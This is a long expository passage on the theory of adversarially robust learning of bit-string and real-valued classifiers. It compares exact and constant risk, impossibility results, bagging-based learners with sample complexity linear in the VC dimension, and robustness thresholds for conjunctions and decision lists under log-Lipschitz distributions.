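The objection does limit what one can conclude. A distribution-free guarantee must hold for every distribution, so a single bad one refutes it, but this is little evidence about typical data. In all the distributions used here, some small change to an input makes it far less likely. When η = 0.001, flipping a relevant bit can change the probability of a string by a factor of 999, and when all the probability is on z, the factor is infinite. Assuming a limit on this factor makes robust learning possible in some cases, although monotone conjunctions remain hard even under the uniform distribution once the adversary's budget is large enough.

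I think the theorem is best read as showing which assumptions are necessary. It means that any guarantee of success under exact risk has to rely on something besides the class and the random examples, but it gives no reason to expect failure on a particular dataset.

### Would more data, computation or knowledge help?

The distribution concentrated on z shows that a learner could not succeed even with an exponential number of examples, despite the word "efficiently" in the theorem.

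Unlimited computing power does not help either. In a footnote, Gourdeau and colleagues restrict the theorem to computable learners, because earlier work implies that a learner able to evaluate uncomputable functions could always succeed with a polynomial sample. The two-function argument does not need this restriction. If both targets produce the same sample, no calculation on the sample can reveal which one produced it, so the learner would need labels that the sample does not contain.

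The impossibility holds even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. Suppose it knows that every input will be 10000 and that the target is either the conjunction of bits 1 and 2 or the conjunction of bits 1 and 3. It still cannot determine the label of 11000. For the same reason, unlimited unlabelled inputs would not help. A theory of robust learning that keeps exact risk and random examples therefore has to restrict which distributions can occur.

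A randomised learner also fails, because the triangle inequality applies to every hypothesis it might output. When all the probability is on z, each possible output has a risk of 1 against at least one of the two targets. So for one of those targets, the learner's output has a risk of 1 with probability at least 1/2.

### Inputs made of real numbers

Gourdeau and colleagues note that a similar argument works when the inputs are vectors of real numbers. Suppose two functions agree at a point x and disagree at a point x′. Moving from x to x′ in a straight line, in steps no longer than ρ, must include a step where the functions go from agreeing to disagreeing. The point just before that step serves as z. In their 2022 paper, they describe this as moving the centre of the ball until the disagreement falls inside it. The argument works for every ρ above zero, so weakening the adversary does not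 avoid the problem.

Threshold functions on the real line are a simple example. Suppose the cut-off is either 0.5 or 0.6, inputs are uniformly distributed between 0.4991 and 0.4999, and the adversary can move an input by at most 0.001. Every training example then has label 0, whichever cut-off is correct. The adversary can move any test input to 0.5, which has label 1 if the cut-off is 0.5 and label 0 if it is 0.6. Every hypothesis mislabels 0.5 for one of these cut-offs and so has an exact risk of 1 for that cut-off, even though thresholds are among the easiest functions to learn in the ordinary sense.

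This distribution has no point of positive probability and no duplicated features. It only leaves a small gap between the data and the place where the label might change, and the adversary can move an input across that gap.

The walk works only if the adversary's steps can connect the two points. If the only inputs are whole numbers and the budget is 1/2, the ball around each input contains only that input. The exact risk then equals the ordinary error, so every class of finite VC dimension is learnable. This exception doesn't apply to bit strings, because a sequence of single-bit flips connects any string to any other.

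### What the proof assumes

The learner receives only random examples, so it cannot query the string whose label it needs. Its hypothesis must label every string 0 or 1.

The proof also makes the substantial assumption that any target in the class can occur with any distribution. The two candidates agree on z and disagree one flip away, so exactly one of them changes its label between these two strings. If the target never changes label within the adversary's reach of an input that can occur, the candidate that changes its label is ruled out, and the learner can safely give the altered string the same label as z. This restriction on the target is the condition under which exact risk and constant risk coincide.

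The proof depends on exact risk, because the triangle inequality fails for constant risk. In the earlier three-bit example, the dictator on bit 1 has a constant risk of 1 against the dictator on bit 2, but the majority has a constant risk of 0 against both, so the inequality would require 1 to be at most 0. The two dictators do not conflict under constant risk, because only the labels of inputs that can occur count, and the dictators agree on those. The theorem is therefore compatible with the results of Hanneke and Shaeiri and of *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026), which guarantee robust learning under constant risk for every class of finite VC dimension.

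## Why do other theorems say that every class of finite VC dimension can be robustly learned?

These theorems use constant risk instead of exact risk, so each training example gives the required label for its whole ball. They also only require the learner to do almost as well as the best function in the class, however badly that function does.

The theorems cover many adversaries besides those that flip bits. A perturbation map U assigns to each input x the set U(x) of inputs that the adversary may replace x with. This set can be a Hamming ball, or all the images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount. The learner knows U, and the same bound on the number of examples holds for every U. Below, "ball" means U(x), whatever its shape.

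### A class of VC dimension 1 that defeats every proper learner

In ordinary learning, ERM works for every class of finite VC dimension, but in robust learning RERM can fail for such a class. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved this in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* by constructing a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn, even when some function in the class has constant risk 0.

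Suppose the learner will receive 100 examples, and that there are 300 inputs whose balls do not overlap. Every function in the class gives label 1 to all 300 inputs, but it also has 100 weak spots, which are points where it gives label 0, each in the ball of a different input. The class has one function for every choice of 100 inputs out of the 300, and no two functions share a weak spot. This is possible with real-valued inputs because each ball contains infinitely many points.

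The VC dimension is 1 because no two points can be shattered. Shattering two points would require one function that gives 0 to both and another that gives 0 to the first and 1 to the second. The first point would then be a weak spot of two functions, which is impossible.

Now let the distribution be uniform over 200 of the 300 inputs, chosen at random. The function whose weak spots lie near the other 100 inputs has constant risk 0. The learner sees at most 100 different inputs, all with label 1. It can choose a function with no weak spots near those, but the function's 100 weak spots must then lie near unseen inputs, each of which is among the 200 with probability at least 1/2. On average, at least 50 of the 200 inputs therefore have a weak spot nearby, so the expected constant risk is at least 1/4. As in the classical no-free-lunch theorem, this implies that for some distribution the risk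 exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

A much larger sample would reveal all 200 inputs. Montasser and colleagues therefore make one such construction for every sample size and combine them into a single class, which still has VC dimension 1. The functions built for one sample size give label 0 to the inputs used for all the others, so they are of no use on those inputs.

An improper learner solves the 300-input problem immediately by outputting the function that is 1 everywhere. It can build this function from the class by taking the majority vote of any three different functions, because at most one of the three labels any given point 0.

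The VC dimension does not predict any of this because it depends only on how functions in the class label fixed points, whereas a robust error can occur anywhere in a ball around an input. This class cannot shatter two points, but for any 100 of the 300 inputs, it contains a function with robust errors at exactly those inputs. So a function with no robust errors on the training sample may have many on other inputs.

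The construction also depends on very large balls. If every ball contains at most k points, RERM needs only about d·log k/ε examples, up to further logarithmic factors. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* credits this bound to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. For strings of 100 bits and a budget of 3, k is 166,751 and its natural logarithm is about 12. RERM thus works on bit strings under constant risk. For strings of n bits, the factor log k is at most about n, because no ball contains more than 2^n strings.

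### The dual VC dimension and the learner of 2019

Montasser and colleagues also proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation map. Their bound on the number of examples depends on a second quantity, the dual VC dimension d*, which swaps the roles of inputs and functions. It is the size of the largest set of functions in the class such that, for every way of assigning 0 or 1 to each function in the set, some input receives exactly those labels from them.

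For classifiers that divide the plane along a straight line, d* = 2. Two crossing lines create four regions, one for each combination of two labels. Three lines create at most seven regions, too few for the eight combinations of three labels.

In this example d* is smaller than d, which is 3, but d* can also be much larger than d. The dictators on strings of 1,024 bits, together with their negations, have d = 11. Their dual VC dimension is 1,024, because the bits of a string can take any combination of values. In general, d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1, and some classes reach this limit. For d = 10, the limit is 2,047.

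The 2019 learner works in four steps:

1. It runs RERM on every subset of the training sample of a certain size, which is proportional to d.
2. It expands the sample to include every altered version of every example, with the original label. This set may be infinite, but the functions from step 1 can distinguish only a limited number of its members, and d* helps to bound that number.
3. It uses boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to the examples that earlier functions got wrong, to find a majority vote that is correct on the whole expanded set.
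4. It reduces the vote to about d* functions without introducing any errors on that set.

About d* functions remain, each of which depends on about d examples, so roughly d·d* examples determine the whole classifier. Suppose that k of the m examples determine a classifier that makes no robust errors on the sample. The calculation for finite classes then applies, with at most m^k possible classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the constant risk is at most

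(k·ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m − k).

With k of order d·d*, the learner needs on the order of d·d*/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors and a term for δ. This bound can be exponential in d because d* can be. Montasser and colleagues left open whether robust learning needs this many examples or whether a better learner could make the number linear in d.

### Two learners based on bagging

Two papers settled the question in 2026. Montasser published *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* in August, and Hanneke and Shaeiri followed in September with an independent proof. Both show that, in the realizable setting, an improper learner needs only on the order of

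(d + log(1/δ))/ε

random examples. This is the same as for ordinary learning, up to constant factors. No better bound can hold for every perturbation map, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the adversary cannot change the input.

For a particular map, robust learning can even be easier. Suppose the adversary can replace any input with any other. Every non-constant function then has constant risk 1, so only the two constant functions are worth considering. In the realizable setting, the learner can tell which is right from a single example, even if the class contains every function and has infinite VC dimension.

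Both learners use bagging, a method that Breiman introduced in 1996. It trains a classifier on many random variations of the sample and lets the classifiers vote. Montasser's version repeats the following steps about d* + log(1/δ) times, up to a constant factor:

1. Choose a number t at random between m/4 and m − 1, and take the first t training examples.
2. Draw t examples from these with replacement, so that some may appear several times and others not at all.
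3. Run RERM on the result.

The output is the majority vote of the resulting functions.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, binomial bagging, tosses a fair coin for each training example and runs RERM on the examples that come up heads. The exact form runs RERM on all 2^m subsets of the sample and takes a majority vote. The exact form is far too slow to carry out, but it makes the proof simple, and a random selection of subsets approximates it well.

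Voting helps because the adversary has to find a single altered input in the ball on which at least half of the functions are wrong. Against one function, it only needs an altered input on which that function is wrong.

Montasser's proof uses this restriction. For each test input, it picks the altered version that RERM's outputs would get wrong most often across many fresh training samples. This choice does not depend on any single sample, so the altered versions can be fixed in advance. The errors then behave like ordinary errors for a class of VC dimension at most d, and a known bound from ordinary learning applies. The same argument fails for a single run of RERM, because the worst altered version then depends on the function RERM returns.

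### Proof that binomial bagging makes few errors

Hanneke and Shaeiri count leave-one-out errors. They take a sample of m examples on which some function in the class makes no robust errors. For each example i, they train the exact form of binomial bagging on the other examples and test it on example i. They claim that the number q of examples for which this test produces a robust error is at most 60d, whatever the sample size and the perturbation map.

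1. For each of the q examples, choose an altered input zᵢ in the ball of xᵢ on which the vote is wrong. The vote came from the subsets that omit example i, which are half of all subsets. At least half of these produce a function that is wrong on zᵢ. So at least a quarter of all 2^m subsets produce a function that is wrong on zᵢ.
2. Averaged over all subsets, a function is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of the chosen inputs. Let g be the fraction of subsets whose functions are wrong on at least q/5 of them. The average is at most g·q + (1 − g)·q/5, so g must be at least 1/16.
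3. Record, for each function, which of the q chosen inputs it gets wrong. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the class produces at most (eq/d)^d different error patterns when q is larger than d. At least 2^m/16 subsets give patterns with q/5 or more errors, so at least 2^m/(16·(eq/d)^d) of them must share one such pattern.
4. If a subset contains example i, RERM returns a function that is correct on the whole ball of xᵢ, including zᵢ. A function that is wrong on zᵢ must therefore come from a subset that omits example i. All the subsets that share the pattern in step 3 omit the same q/5 or more examples, and there are at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets of this kind.
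5. Comparing the two counts gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

The left side of the last inequality grows much faster than the right. At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16·163^d, so the inequality is already false. It remains false for every larger q, which proves the claim. (If q is at most d, there is nothing to prove, and if d = 0, the class has only one function, which makes no errors.)

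The proof does not depend on the size of the balls, because each example contributes only one altered input. It also makes no assumption about the distribution. It does require that RERM make no robust errors on the examples it receives, which is possible in the realizable setting.

### From leave-one-out errors to a number of examples

Now draw m + 1 random examples, train on m of them and test on the last. Since the order of independent examples does not matter, any of them is equally likely to be the test example. The expected constant risk after training on m examples is therefore at most

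60d/(m + 1).

For a class with d = 10 and a sample of 60,000 examples, the bound is 600/60,001, so on average the adversary can cause an error on less than 1% of test inputs. The bound is the same whether each ball contains a thousand points or infinitely many.

This result concerns an average over samples, while PAC learning requires a small risk with probability at least 1 − δ. To guarantee this, Hanneke and Shaeiri train one classifier on the first m/4 examples, another on the first m/4 + 1, and so on up to m − 1, then take a majority vote. If the vote makes a robust error, at least half of the classifiers are wrong on the same altered input, so the vote's risk is at most twice their average risk. That average is of order (d + log(1/δ))/m with probability at least 1 − δ.

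The method can also produce a proper learner for some classes. Suppose there is a number k ≥ 2 such that, for any vote among functions in the class, some function in the class agrees with the majority wherever the minority holds less than a fraction 1/k of the votes. Hanneke and Shaeiri call the smallest such k the projection number. If it is finite, a proper learner needs only on the order of (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples. The class on which every proper learner fails must therefore have an infinite projection number.

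### When no function in the class is perfect

In the agnostic setting, let R* be the lowest constant risk that functions in the class can achieve (or approach). Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to achieve a risk of at most R* + ε, which again matches ordinary learning. Montasser's agnostic bound is larger by a logarithmic factor.

A fixed majority vote no longer works well here, because it discards information about how close each vote was. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner therefore keeps the fraction of functions that vote for label 1. It averages these fractions over classifiers trained on different initial parts of the sample, up to about two thirds of it. It then uses the last third to choose the cut-off above which it predicts 1.

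Their full bound also covers the cases between a perfect function and a poor one. With B = (d + log(1/δ))/m, the learner's risk exceeds R* by at most a constant times

√(R*·B) + B.

If B = 0.0001, the expression is 0.0001 when R* = 0, 0.0011 when R* = 0.01, and 0.0051 when R* = 0.25. So learning a class that contains a nearly perfect function takes far fewer examples than the 1/ε² rate implies.

### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

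The impossibility theorem and the bagging theorems can both apply to the same data. In the earlier example, every input is 10000 with label 0, and the target is either the conjunction of bits 1 and 2 or the conjunction of bits 1 and 3. The learner cannot tell from the sample how the target labels 11000, but constant risk only requires 11000 to get the same label as 10000, which is 0. The conjunction of all five bits labels the whole ball 0, so its constant risk is 0, although its exact risk is 1 for both possible targets.

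The bagging theorems are also much weaker than they may seem. Even when the class contains the target, the best function in the class may have a high constant risk, so a guarantee that holds for every distribution can be vacuous for some of them.

This happens with dictators when bits 1 and 2 are always equal and the other bits are fair coin tosses. Let the target be bit 1 and let ρ = 1. Every dictator then has constant risk 1, because the adversary can flip the one bit that the dictator depends on. The realizable theorem does not apply, and the agnostic theorem guarantees only a risk of at most 1 + ε, which every function satisfies.

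A larger class would not help much. The adversary can turn an input starting with 00 or one starting with 11 into the same string starting with 10. The required label for that string is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, so no function can be right for both, and every function has constant risk of at least 1/2 on this distribution. Exact risk also has a lower bound of 1/2 here, but that is because the learner cannot identify the target, which has exact risk 0.

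The following table compares the two kinds of guarantee for ρ = 1.

| Data and class | Lowest constant risk in the class | Constant risk that bagging guarantees | Exact risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input is 10000; monotone conjunctions | 0 | At most ε | 1 for at least one of the two possible targets |
| Bits 1 and 2 always equal; dictators | 1 | No useful guarantee | At least 1/2 on average over two possible targets |
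| Bits 1, 2 and 3 always equal; halfspaces | 0, from the majority of the three bits | At most ε | At least 2/3 on average over three possible targets |
| Target in the class and stable around every possible input | 0, from the target | At most ε | At most ε |

In the last row, the two risks are equal, so bagging achieves low exact risk with on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples for every distribution and target that meet the stability condition.

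The theorems differ because they measure risk differently, not because some use a cleverer learner. Random examples are enough when constant risk is the right measure and some function in the class has low constant risk. But when the learner has to match a target that changes label near the data, bagging cannot supply the labels missing from the examples.

### Why robust learning can still need more data

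Hanneke and Shaeiri summarise their result by saying that robustness has no additional "distribution-free statistical cost". "Distribution-free" here means that they compare the hardest distributions for robust learning with the hardest for ordinary learning. On a particular distribution, ordinary learning may be much easier than in the worst case, and the gain for robust learning may be smaller.

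*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that this happens in a simple model. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x is a vector of n real numbers, equal to y·θ plus independent Gaussian noise in each coordinate, where θ is an unknown vector of length √n. The adversary may change every coordinate by up to ρ, and the error is constant risk. If the noise's standard deviation is at most a small constant times n^(1/4), a learner needs only one example (x, y) to get an ordinary error of at most 1%. It computes w = y·x and classifies new inputs by the sign of their inner product with w.

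The case n = 10,000 shows why robustness is harder. Let each coordinate of θ be 1 or −1, and let the noise have standard deviation 5. A new input's score is its inner product with w, multiplied by the correct label. The score has mean 10,000 and standard deviation about 2,600, so it is rarely negative and the ordinary error is below 0.01%. If ρ = 1/4, the adversary can reduce the score by a quarter of the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. That is about 10,200, which is more than the mean score, so the robust error is more than 1/2. Most of that sum comes from noise in w, which the learner can reduce by averaging more examples. With four examples instead of one, the adversary can reduce the score by only about 5,400, and the robust error falls below 0.1%.

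In this model, Schmidt and colleagues showed that on the order of ρ²√n examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1%, for budgets between n^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. They also proved that when the noise is proportional to n^(1/4) and θ is drawn randomly, every learner with fewer than about ρ²√n/log n examples has an expected robust error of almost 1/2. So for a fixed ρ, the number of examples needed grows roughly as √n, while ordinary learning needs only one.

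The Gaussian result is consistent with the 2026 bounds. Halfspaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1, so the bounds allow on the order of n examples for a fixed error. In the Gaussian model, robust learning needs fewer examples than that, and ordinary learning needs fewer still.

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, explain the difference using a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the distance between the centres of the two classes relative to the noise. The adversary can move inputs towards the other class, which reduces the effective ratio to r. The best possible excess risk is then about e^(−r²/8)·n/m, leaving out lower-order terms. Without an adversary, the same formula holds with the original ratio in place of r. If the adversary reduces the ratio from 6 to 4, the learner needs about 12 times as many examples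 for the same excess risk.

The reduction depends on how the signal is distributed across the coordinates. Dan and colleagues compare two problems that are equally easy without an adversary. In one, the signal is spread evenly over all n coordinates, and an adversary can remove it completely by making a small change to each coordinate, so no classifier has a robust error below 1/2. In the other, the signal is all in one coordinate, and the same adversary hardly affects it when n is large.

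The classes overlap in these Gaussian models, so no classifier is perfect. But a gap can also appear when a perfect robust classifier exists. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) studied data that a linear classifier can separate with a margin just large enough to withstand the adversary. They showed that for every learner given m examples in n dimensions, some distribution of this kind makes the expected robust error at least of order n/m. A standard learner that maximises the distance between the boundary and the data has an ordinary error of only order 1/m on all the distributions they considered. In 1,000 dimensions, robust learning may therefore need on the order of a thousand times as many examples as ordinary learning.

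Here, too, the robust error matches the 2026 rate. It exceeds the ordinary error because ordinary learning does better than its worst case. A robust learner must locate the boundary precisely enough to leave room on both sides, so it needs examples close to the edge of the gap between positive and negative examples. If the data leave additional room γ beyond what the adversary needs, and the input space has diameter Δ, Bhattacharjee and colleagues obtain a robust error of order Δ²/(γ²m), which no longer depends on the dimension.

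The choice of learner can matter as much as the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, each only slightly correlated with the label. One example is again enough for ordinary learning, but a learner restricted to linear classifiers needs many more to be robust. If the learner first rounds every coordinate to 1 or −1, it undoes any change smaller than 1 and needs only one example to be robust. Schmidt and colleagues found a similar benefit from rounding on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly close to black or white.

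### The cost of computation

Bagging uses few examples, but it may have to run RERM many times. For d = 10 and m = 60,000 examples, the 2019 learner makes on the order of m^d calls to RERM, or about 6 · 10⁴⁷. Montasser's learner needs only about d* + log(1/δ) calls, up to a constant factor, and can make them all in parallel. This number is modest for halfspaces, where d* is about as large as d, but still large for classes in which d* is exponential in d.

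*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* also proves that the dependence on d* is unavoidable for learners that access the class only through RERM. For every d and every sample size, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 such that any learner making fewer than d* calls to RERM fails on at least one of them. On that class, for some realizable distribution, its risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. With d = 10, the learner needs at least 2,047 calls, however many examples it has. In ordinary learning, a majority vote of three classifiers is enough for any d.

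The case d = 1, where d* = 3, shows where the difficulty comes from. On each relevant altered input, at most one function in a large class gives the wrong label, so the majority of any three different functions is always correct. If the learner has only two functions, f and g, there is an altered input with correct label 1 on which only f is wrong, and another with correct label 0 on which only g is wrong. On both inputs, f outputs 0 and g outputs 1. The learner can only guess which input is which, because the two functions give the same outputs on both and the construction keeps this information out of the training data.

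Even a single call to RERM may be infeasible, and some robust learning problems are computationally hard for every method. Gourdeau and colleagues proved this in 2019 by a reduction that works under both definitions of risk, simplifying an earlier result by Bubeck and colleagues. They start with a class that no polynomial-time algorithm can PAC-learn, and encode each input by repeating every bit 2k + 1 times and adding the correct label as one extra bit at the end. An ordinary learner can then just output the last bit. An adversary who can flip k bits can corrupt that label, but cannot change the majority in any block of repeated bits, so the true label stays the same throughout the ball and the two risks coincide. A robust learner has to predict the label without relying on the last bit, so a polynomial-time robust learner would also solve the original problem, which is impossible by assumption.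 Yet if the original class C is finite, on the order of (log |C| + log(1/δ))/ε examples contain enough information to learn robustly, so the obstacle is running time, and more data would not remove it.

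## How many examples are needed when the distribution is well behaved?

The impossibility theorem for exact risk relies on distributions in which a single flip can make an input far less likely. Under the uniform distribution, no flip has this effect, and for some classes a polynomial number of examples is enough. For monotone conjunctions, however, the number grows exponentially with the budget ρ, so learning is efficient only if ρ grows no faster than log n. (Below, "risk" without a qualifier means exact risk, and log n is the logarithm to base 2.)

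### Two conjunctions that look the same in a large sample

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) proves a lower bound on the number of examples needed when the inputs are uniformly distributed and ρ is at most n/4. The bound applies to every learner, including improper learners with unlimited computing time. The proof uses two monotone conjunctions, c₁ and c₂, that each require 2ρ bits to be 1 and have no bits in common.

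A random string satisfies c₁ with probability 1/4^ρ, and it satisfies c₂ with the same probability, independently. Both conjunctions therefore give the label 0 to all m examples with probability

(1 − 4^(−ρ))^(2m).

As long as m is no more than about 0.35·4^ρ (0.35 is (ln 2)/2), the probability is at least 1/2 that the learner sees only zero labels, whichever conjunction is the target.

The exact risk between the two conjunctions is nevertheless large. On average, half of the 2ρ bits that c₂ requires are already 1, and the adversary can set up to ρ more to 1. Suppose an input has at least ρ ones among these bits, which happens with probability above 1/2, and c₁ labels it 0. The adversary can set the rest of these bits to 1, so that c₂ labels the input 1 while c₁ still labels it 0. Gourdeau and colleagues conclude that the risk of c₁ against c₂ is at least (1 − 4^(−ρ))/2, which is close to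 1/2.

The true value is higher, because the adversary can also turn on the bits of c₁. It fails to force a disagreement only if both sets of bits contain fewer than ρ ones, which happens with probability below 1/4, so the risk of c₁ against c₂ is above 3/4. By the triangle inequality for exact risk, every hypothesis has a risk of at least 3/8 against c₁ or c₂. The learner outputs the same hypothesis for both targets whenever its sample contains only zeros. So for at least one target, with probability at least 1/4, it outputs a hypothesis whose risk is at least 3/8.

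Any learner needs at least about 0.35·4^ρ examples to rule out this outcome. Gourdeau and colleagues state the bound as 2^(κρ), for any κ below 2 and any large enough ρ. The bound holds from ρ = 2 when κ = 1, and from ρ = 6 when κ = 1.7.

For ρ = 10, 363,000 examples are still too few for robust learning. Strings of 100 bits are long enough for this pair of conjunctions, and at that length about 7,400 examples are enough for ordinary learning with ε = δ = 0.01. The table shows how quickly the sample sizes needed for the two tasks diverge. The table uses the function that always answers 0, which fits any sample without positive examples.

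| Budget ρ | Bits in the target | Ordinary error of always answering 0 | Exact risk of always answering 0 | Sample size that is still too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% | 350 |
| 10 | 20 | about 1 in a million | 59% | 363,000 |
| 15 | 30 | about 1 in a billion | 57% | 372 million |
| 20 | 40 | about 1 in a trillion | 56% | 381 billion |

Every monotone conjunction is also a decision list and a halfspace, so the same bound applies to those classes. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody earlier used concentration of measure to derive a bound that covers more classes, but it is trivial unless ρ is at least about √n.

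### How the bound grows with the length of the input

Ordinary learning of conjunctions takes on the order of n examples. The robust lower bound is larger than this once ρ exceeds about half of log n, which is only 5 bits for strings of length 1,000.

If ρ = log n, then 4^ρ = n², so the lower bound is still polynomial. It stays polynomial for any fixed multiple of log n, and only the power of n changes. But if ρ grows faster than log n, 4^ρ eventually exceeds every polynomial, and efficient learning is impossible. Gourdeau and colleagues proved this in 2019 using conjunctions whose length grows faster than log n. The 2022 version added an explicit rate, which also gives a bound for each fixed budget.

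This result doesn't need a contrived distribution, but it does need long targets. When ρ = 10, the hard targets have 20 bits, and a learner who knew that the target had at most five bits would see plenty of positive examples. A proof of a positive result therefore has to show why long targets do no harm when the budget is small.

### Log-Lipschitz distributions

The positive results hold for the uniform distribution and for many others. A distribution on bit strings is α-log-Lipschitz if flipping any one bit of any string changes its probability by at most a factor of α. In the theory, α stays constant as n grows.

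The uniform distribution has α = 1. A distribution with independent bits is α-log-Lipschitz if each bit is 1 with probability between 1/(1 + α) and α/(1 + α). For α = 9, the range is 10% to 90%.

The bits may also depend on each other. Suppose each bit is a copy of the same hidden coin toss, with an independent 10% chance of error. Any two bits then agree 82% of the time, yet α = 9 is enough for every n. If instead each bit equals the one before it with probability 90%, the distribution needs α = 81, because a middle bit can match both its neighbours or differ from both. Two fair bits that agree 99.9% of the time need α = 999, and no finite α is enough if they always agree.

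Gourdeau defends the assumption as a compromise. Independent features are unrealistic because, for example, a person's height and weight are correlated. But near-duplicate features bring back the problem of altered inputs that may have no meaning. The examples above suggest that the assumption is stricter than it sounds, since ordinary correlations already give a large α, and the number of training examples needed depends heavily on α.

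The proofs use the fact that, under this definition, any k bits take any given combination of values with probability at least η^k, where η = 1/(1 + α). If we group the strings into pairs that differ only in bit i, the probabilities within each pair differ by at most a factor of α. Each value of bit i therefore has probability at least η, even after fixing any of the other bits, and multiplying these bounds over the k bits gives η^k. This prevents a pattern that involves only a few bits from being too rare to appear in the sample, as it was in the proof of the impossibility theorem.

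### Why conjunctions are learnable when the budget is logarithmic

The standard learner for monotone conjunctions strikes out every bit that is 0 in a positive example. In 2019, Gourdeau and colleagues proved that this learner is robust on log-Lipschitz distributions if ρ is at most a constant times log n. The proof treats short and long targets separately, where a target's length l is the number of bits it requires to be 1.

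**Short targets.** The learner finds a short target exactly:

1. Take a bit that the target does not require. The learner strikes it out as soon as it sees a positive example in which this bit is 0.
2. Such an example fixes the values of l + 1 bits, so its probability is at least η^(l+1).
3. The bit survives m examples with probability at most (1 − η^(l+1))^m, which is at most e^(−m·η^(l+1)).
4. There are at most n such bits. If m ≥ (ln n + ln(1/δ))/η^(l+1), the probability that any of them survives is at most δ.

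The hypothesis then equals the target, so its risk is 0 for every budget.

The learner may not find a long target, but the adversary can rarely exploit this. The hypothesis always requires every bit that the target requires, so it can be wrong only on strings that the target labels 1. To produce such a string, the adversary needs an input in which at least l − ρ of the target's l bits are already 1.

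Each of these bits is 1 with probability at most 1 − η, whatever the values of the others, so on average at most (1 − η)l of them are 1. If ρ is at most ηl/2, the adversary needs an input that exceeds this average by at least ηl/2. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a sum of dependent steps can rise above its expected value, shows that the probability of such an input is at most

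e^(−η²l/8).

This is no more than ε once l ≥ 8·ln(1/ε)/η².

A target therefore counts as long if l is at least the larger of 2ρ/η and 8·ln(1/ε)/η². Calling this boundary l₀, the learner needs

m = (ln n + ln(1/δ))/η^(l₀+1)

examples. It doesn't need to know whether the target is short or long, because it runs the same procedure in both cases.

With ρ = log n, the part of this number that depends on ρ is n raised to the power (2/η)·log(1/η), which is polynomial because η is constant. The exponent is 4 under the uniform distribution, about 9.5 for α = 2, and about 66 for α = 9. Doubling the budget to 2 log n doubles the exponent.

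Gourdeau defines a robustness threshold as a growth rate of the budget at which efficient robust learning is possible but beyond which it is not. For monotone conjunctions on log-Lipschitz distributions, the threshold is log n. The lower bound for the uniform distribution is enough to prove that efficient robust learning is impossible beyond this threshold, since the uniform distribution is log-Lipschitz.

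The logarithm appears only because "efficient" means polynomial. In a remark in their 2021 journal version, Gourdeau and colleagues give the general relation for decision lists with one-bit tests. A learner with r(n) examples can withstand a budget of about log r(n) divided by 4(1 + α)·log(1 + α). Under the uniform distribution, the divisor is 8.

### How close the two bounds are

The formula for m is very loose. For n = 1,024, ρ = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01 under the uniform distribution, it gives about 5 · 10⁴⁵ examples. Most of the looseness comes from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which allows for dependent bits. When the bits are independent coin tosses, the exact binomial probability can replace it. The adversary can turn on a 35-bit target in only 0.83% of inputs, so every target of 35 bits or more counts as long. The learner only has to exactly identify targets of up to 34 bits, for which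 about 4 · 10¹¹ examples are enough.

The lower bound also improves if the two conjunctions have the right length for this ε. Suppose they are disjoint and have 34 bits each. The adversary can make each one true on about 1.2% of inputs, so each has a risk of about 2.4% against the other, and every hypothesis has a risk above 1% against at least one of them. With fewer than about 34 billion examples, all labels in the sample are zero under both targets with probability above 2%, so the learner misses its goal with probability above 1% for at least one target.

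Robust learning in this case needs between 34 billion and 400 billion examples, while about 71,000 are enough for ordinary learning. The standard learner needs at most about 12 times as many examples as the best possible learner. A more sophisticated algorithm could not reduce the number much, because smaller samples often contain nothing that distinguishes the two targets.

The same reasoning shows that 4^ρ is essentially the right rate under the uniform distribution. For a fixed ε, the boundary between short and long targets is 2ρ plus a term of order √ρ, so the standard learner needs about 4^ρ examples, up to a factor of log n and a factor that grows more slowly than any exponential in ρ.

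### From conjunctions to decision lists

The 2021 version's argument for decision lists with one-bit tests has the same two parts as the one for conjunctions. Suppose the target and the hypothesis disagree on some string that leaves each list within its first d tests. At most 2d bits determine where that string leaves the lists, so every string with the same values on those bits gets the same two labels. Together these strings have probability at least η^(2d), so no such disagreement can exist if the hypothesis has an ordinary error below η^(2d).

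The adversary can then cause an error only by making an input fail the first d tests of one of the lists. This means making a conjunction of d bits or negated bits true, which is rarely possible when d is large. So any ordinary proper learner for decision lists works if its target for ordinary error is small enough. Under the uniform distribution with ρ = log n and a fixed ε, that target is of order 1/n⁸.

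Lists whose tests combine up to k bits are harder. In ordinary learning theory, a standard trick reduces them to lists with one-bit tests by turning every possible test into a new feature. The trick fails against an adversary because each original bit appears in many new features. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that flipping log n bits of the original string can change on the order of n new features, far more than a logarithmic budget allows.

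They first found a way around this for k = 2 and for lists without negated bits. The 2022 paper then covered every fixed k, by the following induction:

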